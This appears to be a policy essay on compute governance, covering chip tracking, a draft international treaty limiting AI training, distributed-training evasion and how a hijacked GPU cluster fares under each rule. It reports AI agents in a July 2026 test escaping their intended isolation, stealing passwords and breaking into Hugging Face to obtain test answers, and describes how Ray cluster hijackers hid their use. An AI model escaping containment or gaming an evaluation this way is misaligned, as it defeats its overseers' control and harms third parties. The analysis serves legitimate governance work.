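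A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. The chip must also sign the reply with a secret key, because otherwise a cheap computer left in its place could answer for it.

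If a smuggler moved such a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds, which would reveal that it had moved. If the smuggler kept the chip offline, there would be no reply, and the chipmaker could ask the buyer to show that it still had the chip. The same check could help find chips stolen from a warehouse if the thieves or their customers later connected them to the internet.

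If a hacker in Shenzhen instead takes over the chip while it is in Singapore, the chip still replies within two milliseconds, and the records correctly show it in its usual data centre. A location check cannot detect this kind of theft, however accurate it is, because the chip has not moved. It also cannot detect a Chinese company that rents the chip under its own name or through a shell company.

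The duty to report prohibited users would not help much either. An intruder working for a Chinese military laboratory might count as a prohibited user, but the chipmaker would have no reason to suspect him, because location data does not show who has logged in. The data centre's own usage logs would help more, and the abandoned 2025 conditions would have required the data centre to keep them.

Cost is one objection to compulsory tracking. The Standard reports that the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, but that the company's announcement could partly address lawmakers' concerns. The announcement also weakens the cost objection, since Nvidia evidently considers tracking practical for at least some customers. But Nvidia's requirement covers only certain foreign cloud companies, and other chipmakers may not have comparable technology. Investigating alarms could also be expensive,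 because someone would have to find out whether a missing chip had been smuggled or sent for repair.

The security conditions of 2025 would presumably have cost data centres much more than tracking, because they required guards, independent assessors and separate machines for controlled weights. Tracking is probably better value if the aim is only to catch smugglers, but the security conditions would also have given some protection against intruders, which tracking does not provide.

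## Proposed international limits on AI training

Reporting laws, export controls and security conditions can do some good even if a few people evade them. Some researchers want governments to ban the most dangerous AI development everywhere, but such a ban might fail completely if one developer evaded it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty to establish such a ban.

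### The draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think might take decades. They define a superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consensus (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). A technical body under the council would track chips and check how people use them.

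The draft sets these limits on training:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, training is banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations**, the state must report the run in advance and give the technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
- **Below 10^22 operations**, anyone may train a model without asking.

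The proposed ban would start at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the American laws. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 operations, because many of these models exceed 10^24 and their weights are freely available.

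To enforce these limits, states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 253,440 (16 × 15,840). Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. States would have 120 days to register their clusters and bring them into declared facilities, though owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

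Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They assume that the chips run at half of peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the registration limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. States would then have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

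### Why one breach could be too many

A company that hid a training run from BIS under Biden's order would have left officials with an incomplete picture of the industry, which they could have corrected later. Scher and colleagues hold their agreement to a much stricter standard because a superintelligence built by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with keeping the number of nuclear states low even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons.

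This argument applies to building a superintelligence, not to every breach of the training limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so a secret run of 1.1 × 10^24 operations would very probably do no harm by itself. It would still matter because the same people might attempt a larger one, and because the agreement could collapse if the United States and China suspected each other of cheating.

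Inspectors would also have little time, and a monthly visit would often come too late. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days, and 10,000 would do so in little more than a day.

### Training spread over many small sites

In April 2026 the same team reported a weakness in its definition of a cluster. A developer could divide thousands of chips among many small sites, each below the registration limit, and train one model across them over ordinary internet connections. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls this "a sort of loophole", but adds that the draft already prohibited such training, since it covered chips that work together over a network. Violations would be hard to detect and prove, because an inspector who found one site would see a small cluster that anyone could legally own, and its operator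 could deny that it was part of anything larger.

The team's solution was to add a memory limit. A cluster now needs registration if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the limit. Training a large model takes a lot of memory, and the new limit reduces how many chips an unregistered site can hold. MIRI estimates that a secret network would need five times as many sites and cost nearly twice as much. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales.

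Secret training would still be possible under the memory limit, but it would need a larger network, which is easier to find. MIRI expects such a network to have tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, some of whom would talk. The draft protects informants against retaliation and offers them asylum. It includes payment only as an option, since governments might object to rewarding citizens who inform on their own country.

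The follow-up also relies on inspections, including random ones. The draft would have to change to allow random inspections, because it permits only "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, which require credible information and are limited to 20 a year in any one country. The United States and China must both agree to each inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that inspections are less effective when training is spread over small clusters. It describes informants and records of who has held each chip as more promising, since both could work for small clusters.

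*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the full study behind the follow-up, adds chip tracking and forensic accounting to the countermeasures. Rahman is concerned with developers who arrange their own hardware to avoid regulation. Someone who steals computing power buys no chips and employs no technicians at the sites, so accountants and informants would have less evidence to work with. But the owners of the chips have nothing to hide and would probably report an intruder as soon as they noticed one.

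### When an intruder uses registered chips

Suppose a data centre in Osaka has registered 2,000 H100s, which it uses only to run finished models. An intruder abroad takes control of 1,000 of them and starts training a model. The owner has complied with the agreement, but the intruder is using the chips for something it may prohibit.

No article of the draft mentions stolen computing power. The closest passage is in an appendix, where Scher and colleagues call for physical security at monitored facilities to prevent "unauthorized access or chip diversion". Physical security would not stop someone from logging in remotely with a stolen password, and remote logins would be routine if owners used their chips from elsewhere. A list of preparatory measures also recommends protecting AI projects against misuse by terrorists and rogue states, but does not explain how.

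The main articles are nevertheless broad enough to cover the intruder's training run. They bind states, which must not "permit any entity" within their jurisdiction to exceed the limits. If Japan does not know about the intruder, it has not permitted the run. However, the first article also requires each state to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, and on a strict reading Japan could breach that duty without being at fault. Once Japan discovers a training run above the limits, it must stop the run and report it, whoever is responsible.

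Japan would have a better chance of discovering the run than under any of the national rules, because the draft provides for continuous checks on how registered chips are used. The operator may have to declare its work, and the technical body can repeat some of that work to check the declaration. It can also measure power use and network traffic. The intruder's job would be missing from the declaration, and the measurements might show that the chips were doing undeclared work. The technical body could also restrict the links between chips so that they could run finished models but not train large ones, which would hinder an intruder as much as a dishonest owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar approach in which inspectors first locate the chips and then verify that nobody is using them for a large training run.

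These checks rest on the assumption that the operator or its government is the most likely to cheat. If the measurements did not match the declaration, inspectors might at first suspect the data centre or Japan itself. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build a superintelligence. As a last resort, it allows other states to sabotage or bomb the hardware, provided this is necessary and proportionate.

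Before it came to that, Japan would normally have a chance to explain, because the draft requires a state to acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. Japan would be in a much stronger position if it reported the intrusion first, so the draft gives it a good reason not to hide a theft. Five days is still long compared with the 12 days that 1,000 H100s need to reach the ban's threshold.

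### What other proposals would detect

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training above a threshold. The controls would include tracking chips through a global registry and custody records, checking buyers' identities, and limiting exports and production. The chips would also have built-in limits, such as a cap on the number of operations or a licence that the owner must renew.

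The registry would be of little use against the intruder in Osaka because it would correctly show all 2,000 chips in their usual place, as a location check would. The built-in limits are more promising because they work regardless of who is using the chip. But a cap on operations alone would not separate training runs from ordinary use. If 1,000 chips share a training run of 10^24 operations, each performs only 10^21, and a chip answering customers' questions would exceed that figure in the same 12 days. The cap would have to be combined with another proposed mechanism, such as fixed configurations that restrict which chips can connect to each other.

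Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies 20 mechanisms by what they do and how close they are to working. Five of them are for monitoring, and they would reveal different things about a theft:

| Mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari | What it would reveal about an intruder's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Available now | Extra chip-hours under the account holder's name |
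| Workload classification | Available now if the provider cooperates | That somebody is training a model |
| Identity checks | Near-term | Who the account holder is |
| Power monitoring | Available now for rough detection | That the chips are unusually busy |
| Counters on the chip | Needs research | How many operations the chips have performed |

Workload classification looks most useful in Osaka, where there should be no training. Ansari reports that classification software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

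Counters on the chip would help if they were part of a licensing system. In one design Ansari describes, each chip has an allowance that decreases as it computes. An intruder would use up the owner's allowance, and the owner would probably notice when it ran out early. But chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such systems, and another four years to deploy them widely. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. H100s already count operations, but the counters were designed for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's internal software can reach them.

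### Nuclear safeguards and nuclear theft

Proposals for international limits on AI training often borrow from nuclear law. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

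The NPT mainly regulates governments. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer such weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". Article III requires the other parties to accept safeguards to prevent them from diverting nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. The objective of the IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, is the timely detection of such diversion. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. If a few kilograms of plutonium are missing, the accounts will not balance, whether an official or a thief took them. The state must also report losses above an agreed amount.

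A separate treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, deals with theft. It opened for signature in 1980 and requires states to protect material in international transport, make its theft a crime and help each other recover it. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in use or storage within a country. Safeguards, by contrast, are meant to detect cheating by governments themselves.

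MIRI's draft follows the safeguards model in detail but has very little that corresponds to the physical protection convention. A second agreement could fill that gap by setting minimum cybersecurity standards for registered data centres and requiring every state to punish compute theft and warn the others about it. The EU already requires its members to criminalise serious intrusions.

The nuclear comparison fails on accounting. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall, but an intruder who uses 1,000 chips for a month removes none of them, so inspectors who counted and sealed the chips would find nothing wrong. The police also cannot recover the computing time. A closer parallel would be someone who secretly used another person's reactor to make plutonium. To detect that, inspectors would have to monitor how the reactor was running as well as count the declared fuel.

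### Whether such an agreement is possible or desirable

The most obvious objection is that governments will not sign. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that it does. Scher and colleagues argue that leaders would act if they understood the risk, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade them. They also describe a gradual path in which the United States and China would start with joint declarations and confidential disclosures before accepting limits. This makes the early steps more plausible, but it does not show that either government would eventually let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

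Verification technology could make international limits on AI training easier to agree on. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. A government that would not rely on a rival's promise might accept a limit it could check. Theft complicates verification because a state could falsely blame a prohibited training run on hackers. If hackers were responsible, the host state would need usage records good enough to convince its rivals, who might otherwise assume it had broken the agreement.

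Other critics would find the agreement too intrusive. Inspectors would have access to developers' code and training data, and governments would monitor the jobs of some researchers and restrict what they could study. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, and they suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral control as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That argument is persuasive only to readers who already consider superintelligence a serious possibility, since others would see the surveillance as a certain harm with a speculative benefit.

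Some people might object that the draft is too permissive because a country that left or ignored the agreement would still have its chips and could start a large training run at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay such a country by perhaps a decade or more and leave nothing for intruders to hijack. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so people can go on using existing AI models, and they trust monitoring to reveal misuse in time.

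## One hijacked cluster under every rule, and the goals it harms

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia owns 750 H100s and rents them to local businesses. It imported the chips lawfully before the export rules changed in November 2026. An intruder abroad steals an administrator's password and trains a language model on all 750 chips for 30 days before the company shuts him out. This theft is large by some of the measures in the rules on compute and tiny by others.

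### What the intruder gets

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the intruder achieves 40 per cent of that for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), the formula for training compute (chips × peak speed × share achieved × time) gives

750 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 operations.

| Training compute | Rule or proposal that uses this figure | Time on 750 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days |
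|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft international agreement: approval required | 9 hours | 10 |
| 10^23 | EU indicator for a general-purpose model; biological models under Biden's order | 4 days | 98 |
| 10^24 | Draft international agreement: ban | 39 days | 980 |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of high-impact capabilities | 390 days | 9,800 |
| 10^26 | American reporting laws | 10.7 years | 98,000 |

Few companies own enough chips for an intruder to reach the American threshold in a month, but a few servers would be enough to reach the lowest thresholds.

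The total for the Malaysian cluster is more likely to be too high than too low. An intruder has little chance to tune the network for his job, and he may leave some capacity free so that customers don't complain. If he took only 60 per cent of the cluster's capacity, as some hijackers have done, he would get 4.6 × 10^23 operations. If the company threw him out after a week, he would have 1.8 × 10^23 at most. But if he used 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as the international agreement assumes, he would reach 1.9 × 10^24.

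He has taken 540,000 chip-hours, which someone with about $1.1 million could have rented at two dollars each.

### Hijackings on record

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes real hijackings of AI servers, though for a different purpose. The campaign targeted clusters that run Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines. Ray's control panel accepts jobs without a password because its developers expect owners to keep it off the public internet, but many do not.

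The attackers searched for exposed panels and submitted a job that counted the cluster's processors and AI chips. Another job then took 60 per cent of them, and Ray's scheduler spread the attackers' program to every machine. The attackers looked particularly for A100s, which cost three to four dollars an hour to rent and are the model before the H100. They also hid their use of the chips, so Ray's display showed them as idle.

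The attackers used the machines mainly to mine cryptocurrency. Several gangs competed for the same clusters and shut down each other's mining programs, and often the owners' work too. Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* adds that the group copied passwords, source code, data sets and proprietary AI models, and used the clusters to attack other servers.

In March 2024, Oligo Security, where Lumelsky and Elbaz work, had reported an earlier campaign in which other attackers compromised thousands of exposed servers through the same weakness. By November 2025, more than 230,000 Ray servers were visible on the internet. These were only potential victims, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract hackers. Oligo also sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in making the problem look large.

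Neither figure shows how many AI chips the hijackers controlled. Matching the peak speed of 750 H100s would take about 2,400 A100s, and the details Lumelsky and Elbaz give are on a much smaller scale. In one case, a hidden miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of chip memory, less than a single A100 has.

Mining is also much easier than training to do on stolen machines. Each chip can mine by itself, so a gang can use a few chips in each of a hundred unrelated companies. Chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly, so the intruder needs a big cluster with fast connections or considerable skill at training over slow ones. The Ray campaigns are good evidence that criminals find poorly protected AI clusters and stay in them unnoticed, but weak evidence that anybody could train a model on 750 stolen chips for a month.

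The missing password may matter in court, because under the EU's directive on attacks against information systems, a prosecutor might struggle to name the security measure that an attacker got past by submitting a job to an open control panel. The attackers' later steps, such as taking passwords and disguising their programs, would be easier to punish. The intruder in Malaysia used a stolen password, so he does not have this defence.

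### The same theft under each rule

The table applies each rule to an ordinary criminal who works for himself. Two rows cover rules that are not in force, and one covers a draft treaty.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Whom it targets | Does it cover the intruder? | Does the victim owe anything? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reporting laws | Frontier developers | The same developers | No, he is below 1% of the threshold | No | None: a lawful run of this size is exempt too |
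| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | The same providers | Only if he puts the model on the EU market | Only if it provides a systemic-risk model of its own | Violation if he sells it there without the required documents, otherwise a small coverage gap |
| US chip export controls | Mainly exporters and resellers | Mainly the Chinese military and its suppliers | Probably not | No | Little or none, unless he works for a target |
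| Remote access rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centres | Companies from China and other embargoed countries | No | No | None, unless he works for such a company |
| Identity checks (proposed) | American cloud providers | Foreign hackers and some foreign developers | No | No | Coverage gap |
| Security conditions of 2025 (abolished) | Approved data centres | Hostile users, smugglers and thieves of model weights | No | It would have owed network security and usage logs | Violation by the victim if it neglected them; a coverage gap now |
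| Draft international agreement | States | Anyone who might build a superintelligence | Yes, indirectly: his run needs an approval he lacks | It must register the chips, and Malaysia must stop the run | Violation of the training limits |
| Law against hacking | The intruder | The intruder | Yes | No | Violation |

Nothing in the table is a loophole, because the intruder does not plan his actions to fit the wording of a rule about AI and could not use that wording to defend them. By contrast, a Chinese company could rent the same 750 chips openly. Their total processing performance is about 11.9 million (750 × 15,800), just under the remote access rule's limit of 12 million, so the data centre would not need a licence under that rule to serve the company. It would need one if the company rented ten more chips.

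The November rule's treatment of Malaysia slightly strengthens the argument that an intruder becomes a chip's new end user and so makes a transfer. As the National Law Review explains, most transfers of advanced chips within Malaysia now need a licence, so the argument would apply to a criminal from anywhere, however few chips he took. But the argument would still make ordinary rentals count as transfers, and the separate limit of 12 million would then make little sense in Malaysia. A court would probably reject the argument for that reason.

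The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. The import records would be correct but would not reveal the hijacking. Power records might show that the cluster was busier than its owner's rental income could explain, if the chips had previously been idle for much of the day and somebody compared power use with income.

### A different intruder

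If the intruder works for a Chinese military laboratory, he serves one of the main targets of the chip export controls, so controls that were almost irrelevant now have a clear coverage gap. The remote access rule still does not help much, even if the laboratory belongs to a company that the rule covers, because 750 H100s are below its limit. If he had taken 800, a prosecutor could at least try to argue that he transferred the chips to a restricted use. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for his conduct regardless of the number of chips.

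Under the draft international agreement, China's compliance would be in question as well as Malaysia's. If a Chinese state laboratory ordered the theft, China would be responsible for its own breach, but the breach could be hard to prove because the visible evidence would be a computing run on chips in Malaysia by someone who used a Malaysian company's password.

The most complicated case is an engineer at a large American AI developer who breaks into the Malaysian cluster. If his managers know about it and use the results in the company's next model, the stolen operations should count towards that model's total, since neither California's law nor the EU's method of counting depends on who owned the chips. Usually this would change nothing, because the 7.7 × 10^23 stolen operations are less than 1 per cent of the American threshold. But they would push a developer that had already used 9.95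 × 10^25 operations over the threshold. If it then left them out of its records and claimed to be exempt, it would be breaking the law by hiding them, rather than using a loophole.

If the engineer acts for himself, the company is not developing his private model and would not have to count it. But if he copied some of the company's weights to Malaysia and trained them further, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the company to report the unauthorised access. An engineer who misuses his employer's chips is also the kind of insider that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise to protect their models against.

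### An AI agent as the intruder

In July 2026, AI systems belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The systems were agents, models with tools for carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they were supposed to have no internet access. They got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software, found other people's passwords online, and attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test.

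The agents did use other people's computing power. They ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers that process data sets, and used a machine rented by another company's customer as a base for part of the attack. But OpenAI's account of the intrusion does not mention them taking over AI chips, training a model on the servers or mining cryptocurrency. The agents were after test answers, and the computing power was a means of reaching them. The incident shows that AI agents can enter and control another company's machines, but it is not an example of stealing compute to build a model.

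Unlike a human thief, the agents belonged to a firm that regulators can find. OpenAI shut down work involving this family of models and locked away the weights within days of discovering its part in the attack. Police could not have stopped an anonymous hacker that way. A rule for developers can also require such a firm to test its agents, contain them and report what they do.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits this case less well than the human thief's. A prosecutor cannot charge a model, and OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended result of its tests, so perhaps nobody had the necessary intent to defraud. Hugging Face might still have a civil claim, such as negligence.

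A developer might not have to report such an incident. California's law requires a report only if someone has died or been injured, and the FRONTIER Act, whose July version has no such condition, is still a bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, since OpenAI had never released it. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, although it ran with fewer safeguards in the tests than customers get. Sol's involvement would give the European Commission a stronger reason to expect a report.

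A responsible firm is useful only if it notices what its agents are doing. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on. In late June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged an evaluation of the same kind, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop it.

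The investigation used far more chip time than the theft in Malaysia. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) quotes a statement that OpenAI was spending "millions and millions of GPU hours" on it, and puts the cost at about $4 million if the company used chips of the H100's generation. Even two million chip-hours would be nearly four times the 540,000 stolen in the example. A large developer could therefore miss a theft of that size amid the ordinary variation in its workload, while a small cloud company would lose its whole cluster.

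### Visibility and safe conduct

The Malaysian theft hardly affects what governments know about who is training powerful models, because officials would not have heard about the same training run on rented chips either. The harm becomes serious at around 9,800 chips for a month in Europe and ten times as many in the United States. Officials would expect to know about a model trained at that scale, but they would find the wrong company in the billing records.

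Sastry and colleagues also suggest that governments could use public information about an organisation's computing power to estimate what it can build. Theft makes such estimates wrong for both the victim, which can use less than it owns, and the intruder, which can use more. An error of 750 chips would not matter in an estimate for a whole country, but it might in an estimate for a particular criminal group.

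Reporting laws are also meant to make developers behave carefully. An anonymous intruder who sells his model in Germany will presumably ignore the EU's rules on documentation and copyright. That does real harm, but mostly not to safety, because the EU requires risk assessments only for models with systemic risk, and his run is about 8 per cent of the size at which it presumes that risk. The theft could harm safety more by disrupting an honest developer. Like the owners whose work the Ray hijackers shut down, a developer might lose the chips it was using to test a new model before release, and be tempted to release it on time anyway.

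### Rival states and criminals

The theft of 750 chips would barely affect the contest between the United States and China. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could have remote access to 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase China's supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60 per cent. The stolen cluster is about a tenth of 1 per cent the size of that remote capacity. At the same efficiency, the rented chips would take 48 minutes to do the work that the intruder does in a month.

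These figures rely on outside estimates of a trade that companies do not fully report. But even if the true number of rented chips were a tenth of the estimate, they would finish the same work in about eight hours. The remote access rule also does not require a licence for a Chinese company to rent 750 H100s, so its drafters evidently thought China could have that much more computing power without much harm.

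A state may still want stolen chips for work it could not do on rented ones. A cloud company might refuse a customer that was training a model to find flaws in power stations, or might tell the police. The harm then depends on the project, and comparing chip totals would miss it. Theft would also matter more if governments closed the rental market, because the same 750 chips would be a larger share of what remained.

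Criminals can do a lot of damage with much less computing power than a national AI programme needs. Compute thresholds mostly don't cover this risk, because they measure the compute used to train new models, and a criminal can download an existing one and perhaps fine-tune it, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Engineers estimate the compute for ordinary training at about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take

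6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 750 chips would do this in under two and a half minutes, and 16 chips would do it in under two hours. The computation used is about 1/2,400 of the lowest European indicator. Even under the draft international agreement, nobody would need to register those 16 chips or ask for approval.

Running a finished model adds nothing to its training compute. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 for the same model. Chips usually work less efficiently at this than at training, but even if a single server with eight H100s achieved only 10 per cent of its peak speed, it would generate about 5,600 tokens a second. That is enough for almost a million fraudulent messages of 500 tokens every day. The whole Malaysian cluster could generate about 90 million a day.

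Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing out of compute-based rules, mainly to protect privacy, and use other methods for dangerous models that need little compute. That seems right, since a rule that covered 4.2 × 10^19 operations would apply to a great many students and small firms. But this exclusion means compute thresholds were never going to keep such models from criminals, whether they steal chips or rent them.

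Stealing computing power saves criminals money and helps hide their identity. Renting eight chips for a month costs about $11,500 at two dollars per chip per hour and leaves a payment record, while hijacking them costs nothing and the use is recorded under the victim's name. This does moderate harm to the goal of denying computing power to criminals, because identity checks at cloud companies are still voluntary and a false name may be easier to arrange than an intrusion. The harm may grow if intrusion becomes easier. OpenAI expects criminals to deliberately attack companies with groups of AI agents like its own, and considers this a near-term threat. It said this while explaining its own security failure, but it also has unusually direct evidence of what such agents can do.

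### Secure data centres and a global limit

Every hijacking harms the goal of secure data centres, but the number of operations the intruder runs is a poor measure of that harm. If the Malaysian company has eight chips in each server, the intruder controls about 94 servers and can probably read whatever customers have stored there. The Ray campaigns show that hijackers who come for the chips may also take data, models and passwords. An intruder who mined cryptocurrency on ten chips and copied a frontier developer's weights would do far more harm than one who used all 750 chips to train a mediocre model.

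The hijacked cluster is 47 times the size at which the draft international agreement would require states to register it, and the intruder would pass the agreement's limit for unapproved training in about nine hours. At 16-bit precision, he would end the month at 77 per cent of the limit above which the draft bans training outright. At 8-bit precision, which the drafters assume, he would pass that limit after 16 days and end the month at nearly twice the limit.

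Even so, the theft would probably not produce anything close to a superintelligence. Under the main assumptions, training even DeepSeek-V3 took about four times as many operations as the intruder performs. The greater harm would be to trust between governments. A month of undeclared training on registered chips would suggest to other countries that the monitoring did not work, or that Malaysia was hiding something. A ban would also make theft more tempting, since people could no longer lawfully rent chips to train a large model.

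### Two arguments about thieves and rules

A rule can still be useful if a thief can ignore it. The driving test improves the driving of everyone who takes it, even though some people drive without a licence. California's law does much the same for large AI developers, whose reports are just as complete when somebody in Malaysia has lost control of 750 chips. Export controls can also be worthwhile if they greatly reduce the computing power China obtains, even though hackers recover a little of it.

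The argument is stronger when the thief is the person officials wanted to affect. Trump's 2021 order was meant to help investigators identify foreign hackers on American servers, and a hacker who uses a stolen account defeats it completely in his own case. Identity checks would still have forced him to break into an account instead of easily renting a server, and left him with an angry victim who wants to find him. That benefit is modest if stolen passwords are cheap. The argument is stronger still against a global ban, because its drafters say that even one superintelligence would be too many. They would have to show that monitoring stops an intruder in time, not just that most governments comply.

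The opposite argument is that theft is irrelevant because the rules never addressed thieves. This is a sound way to read a law on developers. Requiring hackers to publish safety plans would achieve little, since they already face prison for the intrusion and have no intention of complying. It would also be unfair to accuse California's legislature of careless drafting because its law does not prevent theft.

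But the same argument would apply to the Chinese military. The chip controls impose no duties on it, yet they exist because of its access to computing power. If it can obtain that power by hacking, the people who run the controls have a reason to care, regardless of who applies for the licences. How much they should care depends on how much it obtains, and 750 chips for a month would not be a good reason to redesign the export system.

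A defender of the argument could fairly reply that all known thefts have been small and that most of the stolen power went into mining, but the evidence for this is thin. Lumelsky and Elbaz could count exposed servers much more easily than the chips attackers controlled, and the hijackers made busy chips look idle. The American reporting laws would do little to supply the missing information. If someone took 10,000 chips for a month, officials might learn of it only if the owner decided to tell them.
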